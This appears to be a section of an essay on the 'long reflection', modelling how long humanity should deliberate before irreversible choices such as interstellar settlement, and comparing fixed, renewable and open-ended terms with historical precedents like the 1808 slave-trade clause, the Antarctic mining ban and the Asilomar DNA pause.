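A long reflection can also end because people abandon it. Suppose it collapses with probability b each year, and humanity then keeps a share s of the value it could have achieved by stopping deliberately at that moment. The share might be close to 1 if an impatient but decent group launched the first probes, or close to 0 if a dictator imposed his own values forever.

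Each year's expected loss from collapse is then b(1 − s) of the value available at the time. Including this loss changes r in the formula to r + b(1 − s). The table again uses steady learning, with k = 1/1,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Keeps all the value | Keeps 90% | Keeps half | Keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 years | 3,800 years | 2,800 years | 2,200 years |
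| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 years | 2,200 years | 980 years | 580 years |
| 1 in 50 | 4,500 years | 300 years | No reflection | No reflection |

The 1 in 50 chance is close to the yearly risk that a fifty-year-old constitution will end. At that rate, the reflection isn't worth starting if a collapse would destroy half the value. The reflection would probably collapse within a few decades, so people would do better to choose at once, despite their present ignorance.

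If a collapse would leave people no worse off than choosing to stop, the risk of one doesn't shorten the best plan, because they can keep learning until it happens. But they are unlikely to finish. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 50 each year, the reflection would last about fifty years on average, however much longer they intended it to last. It would raise the chance of a good choice only from 10% to about 14%, compared with 95% if the reflection never collapsed. People would then gain far more from making the reflection less likely to collapse than from better estimating its ideal length.

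### How published models treat the same trade-off

The formula for steady learning has the same form as Bostrom's formula for when to launch superintelligence. His initial risk of disaster corresponds to a, his rate of safety progress to k, and the death rate he assumes before the launch to r. The two formulas are identical if nobody dies after a successful launch. The results differ so much because Bostrom counts the deaths of existing people, at an assumed rate of 1 in 40 a year, which is 2,500 times the yearly risk in the main example here. At that death rate, with moral learning at 1/1,000 a year, the formula gives a reflection of zero length. A person-affecting view and an impersonal one can therefore lead to opposite advice even if their proponents agree on how fast people learn.

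*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. Following Bostrom, Gan separates the danger that builds up each month a system exists from the danger of moving to a more powerful one. The long reflection has the same structure, with a yearly risk while people wait and a single large risk when they make the final choice. Taking longer lets more of the yearly risk build up, and it reduces the risk of the final choice only if people use the time to learn.

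In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. The final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research must halve the danger 5.8 times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the expected rate of progress. The regulator allows 30 months for all of development, so it can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as expected. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows whether it will be.

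A treaty for a long reflection would face the same problem. Suppose it promised a 90% chance of a good choice and an end within 1,000 years. If humanity started with a 10% chance, steady learning could meet both conditions only if the learning rate k were at least 1/455, more than twice the rate in the main example. The drafters could allow more time or accept a lower chance of success, but they couldn't guarantee both figures without knowing how fast people would learn.

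*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* presents a preliminary model suggesting that extra work on designing a good process of reflection could plausibly be worth five times as much as extra work on AI safety. That comparison may help people decide where to put their effort now, but it is of little use for estimating how many years the process should take.

### What the numbers cannot settle

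The model's inputs are guesses, but some affect the result much less than others. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the best length is 4,500 years if people have a 10% chance of choosing well today, and 3,900 years if they have a 50% chance. If they start at 10% but can never get above 60%, it is 4,400 years. So people who disagree a lot about how wise humanity is now, or could ever become, can still roughly agree on how long to reflect.

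The speed of learning is a far more serious gap. Chalmers's guess about philosophy gives a rough check. If the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions rose from 50% to between 60% and 70% in 200 years, k would be between about 1/900 and 1/390, and the best length would be roughly 2,100 to 4,100 years. But this estimate uses one philosopher's guess about his profession as a measure of humanity's wisdom, and it assumes that the pace of learning stays the same for millennia.

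The assumption of constant risk is equally doubtful. If danger is high now and falls later, as Ord hopes, people may be right to continue reflecting through a dangerous century because much safer ones will follow. If cheap biotechnology makes each century more dangerous than the last, they should stop earlier than the formula implies. The assumption that understanding never gets worse is also optimistic. If understanding rises and then declines, the best time to stop is before the peak, because the gains near the peak are too small to justify even a slight risk.

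A deeper problem is that people have to judge whether a choice is good by the values they are still examining. Imagine a religious movement that is 99% sure it already knows what to do with the galaxies. By its own standards, a is 0.01 instead of 0.9. With the other inputs of the main example, the formula gives a reflection of ten years for the movement and 4,500 years for a group with serious doubts. The movement may be badly overconfident, but its opponents can't use the formula to prove this without assuming the answer to the moral question.

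The formula would also not distinguish learning from value drift. If each generation becomes more confident in values it has merely grown used to, its estimate of q will rise just as it would if people were getting wiser, so a society could follow the stopping rule correctly and still lock in a mistake.

Finally, people would learn about k and r along the way, so a length calculated at the start could soon be out of date. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century and k is equally likely to be 1/100 or 1/10,000. The best single length to set in advance is about 16,000 years, which gives a 77% chance of success. If people discovered the true value of k early on, they could stop after 680 years if it were 1/100 or continue for 22,900 if it were 1/10,000, which would raise their overall chance of success to 86%.

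Bostrom makes a similar point with a model of safety testing. The initial risk from a new AI system could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and developers test the system each time research has cut its risk by another fifth. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then depends on the test results. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue the research if it keeps failing.

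Participants in a long reflection would have no test this direct, so they would have to rely on weaker signs, such as agreement between separate communities or how often people return to views they had abandoned.

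## Fixed terms, open-ended periods and no separate period

People taking part in a long reflection will probably never be certain that they have thought long enough. If they can't agree whether to stop, the outcome depends on the default. Under some rules the reflection continues until people vote to end it, and under others it ends unless they vote to continue.

A fixed term ends on a date set in advance, while a renewable term can be extended past that date. People could instead set only a minimum or only a maximum length, or leave the end open until they meet some condition. They could also have no separate period and reflect while humanity expands into space.

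| Arrangement | When the reflection ends | Danger of stopping too early | Danger of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | On a set date | High if people learn more slowly than expected | Low |
| Minimum | Some time after a set date | None before the date | The minimum does nothing to prevent it |
| Maximum | By a set date at the latest | High, because people may stop at any time | Low |
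| Renewable term | On a set date, unless people extend it | Returns at every renewal | Grows if renewal becomes routine |
| Open-ended period | When people meet a condition or decide to stop | High if stopping is easy | High if stopping needs wide agreement |
| Reflection alongside expansion | There is no separate period to end | The first irreversible steps come at once | None |

Stopping too early can reduce the chance of success far more than stopping too late. In the main example of the earlier model, learning is slow, waiting adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per century, and the best length is 4,500 years. Stopping after 200 years would cut the chance of success from 95% to 26%, while continuing 400 years too long would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But stopping late does little harm only when the risk is low. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would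 have a 48% chance of surviving the extra 400 years.

If the reflection never ended, and 10 billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next 500 million years, each to the age of 80, about 6 × 10^16 people would live in total. That is less than a billionth of a billionth of the 10^35 lives in Bostrom's lower estimate for the whole future. A total utilitarian would therefore think an endless reflection almost as bad as extinction. Someone who cared mainly about preventing misery might be content with it, provided life on Earth was pleasant.

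### A veto that lasts forever

The main argument for setting a date comes from Hanson:

1. Holding back irreversible change for centuries would itself change society, including people's attitudes to change.
2. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal.
3. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end.
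4. The period might therefore last forever.

Hanson takes the proposal to mean that humanity would act again only after reaching a strong enough consensus. In a passage of his book that Hanson quotes, Ord sets a looser condition, that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aims before each irreversible step. But somebody has to judge when humanity is confident enough, and a group that likes the static world can always say that more reflection is needed.

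The ban on commercial whaling shows how a temporary measure can last past its review date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider by 1990. Lifting the ban takes three quarters of the votes. Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left the commission the next year. The ban is still in force. Many member states now oppose whaling on principle, even where whales are plentiful, which looks like the second step of the argument. Their opposition could equally be moral progress of the kind a long reflection is supposed to produce, and the voting record is consistent with both.

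A fixed term removes this veto because the reflection ends on a set date unless those who want it to continue persuade others to extend it. A small group can no longer prolong it by refusing to agree. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to allow more thought about especially important actions. A 200-year ban on interstellar launches would come much closer to that than an indefinite halt to irreversible change.

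A date would also give participants something to look forward to. Someone born in the 150th year of a 200-year term could expect to see the end of it, or at least to have children who would. A fixed date also makes an agreement easier to check. If governments agree to launch nothing toward another star before 2300, anyone who detects a launch in 2250 knows it breaks the agreement. An agreement to wait until humanity is wise enough would be harder to check, because a government that launched in 2250 could claim the condition had already been met.

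However, a renewable term can give a veto to those who want to end the reflection. If renewal requires a strong consensus, a small group can end the reflection by withholding its consent until the term expires. Requiring only a simple majority would weaken that veto, but a narrow majority could then make everyone else wait another term.

### What a deadline does to the people who face it

Nobody would know the right end date when setting a fixed term. In the earlier model, people who could adjust the length once they discovered how fast they were learning succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for people who had to fix it at the start. The model also overstated how well a fixed term would do, because it assumed that people chose the best date given what they knew. In practice they would bargain over it, and might settle on 300 years because one side wanted 100 and the other 500.

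Once the end date was fixed, groups would have little reason to settle anything much before it. A group that concedes a point in the 50th year of a 300-year term gains nothing it could not gain by conceding in the 290th, and in the meantime it has less to trade. Serious bargaining would therefore fall to the last generation or two. They would have three centuries of philosophy to draw on, but they might have to agree on how to divide the galaxies within a decade.

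They might also be getting ready to race. If a ban expires at midnight on a known date, every group that wants a head start will have ships waiting. A group that expects the others to launch at midnight has a reason to launch the day before, which gives the others a reason to launch the day before that. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it implies that the agreement could unravel from its last day to its first. In laboratory games with a known final round, people usually cooperate for longer than this reasoning predicts, many of them until shortly before the end. But cooperation often breaks down in the last few rounds, and a single breakdown would be enough to end a long reflection.

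This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the temptation to leave fades as the end approaches, but that finding was based on the assumption that finishing the reflection was worth more to each group than leaving first. The assumption is reasonable if the period ends with a settlement that everyone honors, but not if the ban ends without one.

So a fixed term needs a fallback, a division of space that takes effect on the final date if people have agreed on nothing better. Equal shares per person would be an obvious choice. A fallback would weaken the incentive to race, but any group that expected more from the fallback than from a negotiated deal would stall until the date came. Under equal shares, a bloc with 10% of the world's people would get 10% of the galaxies, so if it expected only 6% from negotiation, it would have reason to let the talks fail.

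### The case for leaving the end open

MacAskill thinks humanity should be able to take as long as it needs. In the 2018 interview that Hanson quotes, MacAskill adds that time is not a scarce commodity. If he is right, a deadline sacrifices the freedom to finish the work in order to save time, which humanity has in abundance.

One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* complains that the search for a better name has put too much weight on the word "long". The participant prefers coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, because its definition doesn't depend on how long that takes. Another participant defends an open-ended AI pause on similar grounds, arguing that the many competing theories about the lasting solution all need time, so it makes sense to secure the time before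 choosing among them.

Ord would have no formal structure for the debate and would lift the hold on each technology as people finished assessing it. Each major choice would in effect have its own open-ended period, so no assembly could declare the whole reflection finished. This suits the variety of decisions that might have to wait. Stocker's list of momentous decisions includes space settlement, contact with alien civilizations, changes to the human genome and geoengineering, and there is no reason to expect humanity to be ready for all of them in the same year.

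But people can't decide when to lift a ban through informal debate alone. If 60% of philosophers think that space settlement is safe and 40% think it would be a catastrophe, someone has to decide whether the ships may leave. The bans need a rule for when they end, with a test for agreement and a voting threshold. If the process is informal, the strongest party has a good chance of setting that rule.

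Dai wants people to correct their flaws before they build anything extremely powerful, so he sets a condition rather than a date. He also worries that collective overconfidence will lead people to end the process early, which he says could itself be an existential catastrophe. This worry is a serious problem for his condition, because the people who decide whether humanity has corrected its flaws may still have them. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, someone defends grand names for grand projects, citing the Age of Reason and the Enlightenment. Dai replies that those names are examples of the overconfidence he criticizes, and asks whether the other person has read the philosophy of the time. If a long reflection had been under way in 1790, the same overconfidence might well have led people to vote to end it too early.

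A minimum term protects against this better than any condition, because people can't end the period early just because they feel wise. The term would have to be long enough for the overconfident generation to die and its successors to look back at its beliefs. Dai doesn't propose a minimum term, but one seems to follow from his fears.

### What past deadlines did

#### The slave trade and 1808

The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment to that protection before then. The delegates had no evidence that the country would be ready for a ban in 1808. A committee had suggested 1800, and a delegate from South Carolina got the date changed to 1808. James Madison objected that "twenty years will produce all the mischief that can be apprehended" from the trade.

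The bargain held for the full twenty years, and Congress acted as soon as it could. President Jefferson called for a ban in December 1806 and signed one in March 1807, which took effect on January 1, 1808. But nothing in the Constitution ended the trade on that date. The date only allowed opponents of the trade to seek a ban, and imports could have continued if Congress had been deadlocked.

Merchants also used the time they had left before the ban. By 1798 every state had banned or suspended the Atlantic slave trade under its own laws, but South Carolina reopened it at the end of 1803, and ships brought about 40,000 captives into Charleston over the next four years. If governments announced that a ban on interstellar probes would begin in twenty years, they should expect a similar rush to launch probes before the deadline.

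#### Antarctica and 2048

The ban on mining in Antarctica does not expire in 2048, although people often say it does. The ban is part of the environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which governments signed in 1991 and which came into force in 1998. Until 2048, they can change the protocol only if all the treaty's consultative parties, the states with a vote, agree. After that, any one of those states can call a conference to review it.

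The review will make lifting the ban only slightly easier. A majority of parties would have to back the change, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the current voting states would then have to ratify it, including all of those 26, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force. Any one of the 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify. The drafters chose this arrangement deliberately, and it is very close to the veto by a few that Hanson fears.

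They also let any state give notice that it is leaving if a change adopted by a conference has not taken effect within three years, and the state can then leave two years after giving notice. That makes the veto tolerable, since a frustrated state need not wait forever. A long reflection could not copy this, because one government that left to launch its own probes could end the reflection for everybody.

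The arrangement has not yet reached its review date, but it does show that governments will accept a ban with no end date if they know when they can reopen the question. The protocol also depended partly on luck and timing, because an earlier agreement that would have allowed mining under strict rules failed after Australia and France refused to support it in 1989.

#### Jefferson's expiring laws

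In September 1789, Jefferson proposed to Madison that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. He anticipated the reply that each generation can repeal whatever it dislikes, but argued that the power to repeal is not enough because legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them, and private interests lead them astray. A law that lasts until people repeal it can therefore survive without majority support. Jefferson raised the same worry as Hanson two centuries earlier, about ordinary legislation.

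In his answer of February 1790, Madison wrote that most property rights depend on laws, so if the laws all lapsed together, there would be violent struggles between people who wanted to revive the old arrangements and people who wanted new ones. He also expected property to lose value as the expiry date approached. He would presumably have predicted trouble in the last decade of every term of a long reflection.

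No country adopted Jefferson's plan, though many legislatures now put expiry dates on particular laws. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Congress passed a law giving the government new surveillance powers and set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It kept renewing the others until some lapsed in 2020, when the two houses could not agree on another extension. So a law with an expiry date can become permanent without proof that it worked, or lapse without anyone deciding that it should.

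#### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The group also called for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. They kept the most hazardous experiments off limits.

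The pause lasted seven months, and scientists seem to have respected it. A scheduled meeting gave them an occasion to ask whether they had met the condition for ending it. An open-ended pause has no such occasion if nobody has to meet. Yet they resumed the work before they knew much about its risks, and most of those who decided were scientists who wanted to get on with it. They turned out to be right that the early experiments were safe. People who wanted to settle the galaxy would have the same conflict of interest if they voted on when to start, and it would take far longer to find out whether they were right.

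### Doing without a separate period

Reflection may not need a period of its own. If a civilization makes decisions well enough, it could keep reflecting for as long as it exists and take up new questions as they arise, including some that matter only on one planet. People who hold this view can still want humanity to think for a very long time, but they doubt that it can identify a stage called "the reflection" and then finish it. They also think it would be unwise to commit to any particular version now, with or without an end date, because nobody yet knows what a good process requires.

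Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, supports part of this view. It argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence what gets locked in, when, and whether it happens at all. They could then work to prevent one lock-in at a time without first agreeing on a grand pause. But the same forecast makes it risky to rely on a process with no deadlines. If a lock-in could come within decades, a debate that takes centuries will help only if somebody delays the lock-in.

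Critics who fear that a static society would reason badly would have people reflect and settle other galaxies at the same time. One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives a good reason for at least some expansion. People have moral experience only of the situations they have lived in, so their judgments about very unfamiliar ones are unreliable, like a trend line extended far beyond the data. A century in a large space settlement might teach people more about life in space than a thousand years of argument on Earth. The participant suggests moving forward a little, seeing what happens, and then discussing the next step.

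Space settlers could also spend most of their travel time on the long reflection. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kao points out that they may be in transit for thousands or millions of years, and asks why they should not reflect then. They could organize their societies as they liked, and Kao thinks settling space might encourage moral progress and make humanity safer. If the travelers decided the venture was wrong, Kao says, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

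#### A fleet that nobody can recall

Suppose total utilitarians set out in a fleet for a star 100 light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light, to found a society of enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts total utilitarianism with critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If 10 billion people each have a welfare of 0.5, a total utilitarian counts the population as worth 5 billion. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 1, each life counts as −0.5, and the population is worth −5 billion.

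After 300 years, people on Earth become convinced that the threshold view is right, and they send a message to the fleet. It arrives 33 years later, when the ships have two thirds of the journey left.

The ships may be unable to come home. A rocket that speeds up once and slows down once might have to weigh 100 times as much at launch as it would with empty tanks. To stop halfway, return and stop again at home, it would need four speed changes of the same size instead of two, and its launch weight would have to be 10,000 times its empty weight. A fleet without that extra fuel could stop in empty space but not return.

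Even with enough fuel, the crew might refuse. They would be descended, thirteen generations on, from people who volunteered for this particular plan, and they would die before reaching the planet. It is hard to believe they would destroy themselves because of a philosophical argument from Earth. If each of 1,000 ships had a 99.9% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obeyed would be only 37%, and one ship might be enough to found the settlement.

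Faster ships make the problem worse. If the fleet traveled at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive after 101 years, and a message that left Earth ten years after the launch would get there nine years too late. Only about 14 years would have passed on board, because clocks on a fast ship run slow compared with those on Earth. Travelers would have much less time for the reflection that Kao hopes they will do on the way.

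People who stayed behind could do even less about rivalry among fleets. *For A Deep Reflection* warns that unplanned settlement could lose most of the future's value to ruthless competition for resources, or to a single civilization that sets off a cosmic catastrophe. Settlers who paused to reflect would risk losing territory to those who didn't.

Humanity can correct a mistake about a fleet like this one only if it finds the mistake before the launch. Even people who want to reflect continuously would need a ban on such launches and a rule for when to lift it. This doesn't show that reflection must have a formal beginning and end. Nor does it count against expansion that people can reverse, such as settlements in the Solar System that still depend on Earth for some supplies.

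### A 200-year minimum with 50-year renewals

One mixed design would forbid interstellar launches for at least 200 years and then hold a vote every 50 years on whether to extend the ban. The 200-year minimum protects against early overconfidence, and the votes keep the ban from continuing just because nobody can agree to end it. The table applies the earlier model's formula to four situations, again starting from a 10% chance of a good choice. "Fast" means the chance of a bad choice halves about every 7 years, and "slow" means about every 700 years.

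| Learning and risk | Best length | Chance of success at the best length | Chance of success if people stop at 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learning, risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | 91 years | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Fast learning, risk of 1 in 6 per century | 39 years | 91% | 69% |
| Slow learning, risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | 4,500 years | 95% | 26% |
| Slow learning, risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 per century and doubles every century | About 700 years | 49% | 26% |

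If learning is fast and the risk is low, the minimum makes people wait 109 years longer than necessary, though this barely worsens the final outcome. The people who live through those years would bear most of the loss, and that loss would be much greater if the ban covered superintelligence as well as probes.

The second row shows the main weakness of the minimum. If waiting is dangerous and people learn quickly, 200 years is far too long. The drafters could allow an early end when the danger rises above some level, but impatient groups would then exaggerate the danger, and the exception would need its own test and voting threshold.

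Slow learning is also a problem, because people would have to renew the ban 86 times in a row to reach 4,500 years. If each vote had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of passing all 86 would be about 1%. Allowing for every point at which the ban might lapse, humanity's chance of success would be 61% instead of 95%. Even with a 99% chance per vote, it would be only 84%.

Longer renewals would help. If each vote doubled the ban's length, to 400 years, then 800, 1,600 and 3,200, only four votes would be needed. With a 95% chance of passing each one, the overall chance of success would be about 81%. A commenter on Hanson's post proposed a similar scheme for life extension, in which people would live for 10,000 years and use the time to decide whether they wanted a million, and after that a billion. However, a vote to extend the ban by 1,600 years would bind some sixty generations, and it would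 probably be harder to win than a vote to extend it by fifty.

Frequent votes are more useful when the risk is rising. In the last row of the table, people should stop after about 700 years. If they noticed the danger one term late and stopped at 750, their chance of success would fall only from 49% to 47%. If they stopped at 1,000, their chance would be 19%, and a plan fixed at 4,500 years would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Under the doubling scheme, they could stop at 800 years with a 46% chance of success, but if they missed that vote, the next would come at 1,600 years, too late to help.

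One way to combine the two would be to let the terms grow longer but require a review of the risks every 50 years, with reviewers who could call an early vote. The reviewers would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to end or keep the ban. The design also assumes that the ban will survive its first 200 years. If its failure rate were 2% a year, roughly that of a fifty-year-old constitution, it would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long.
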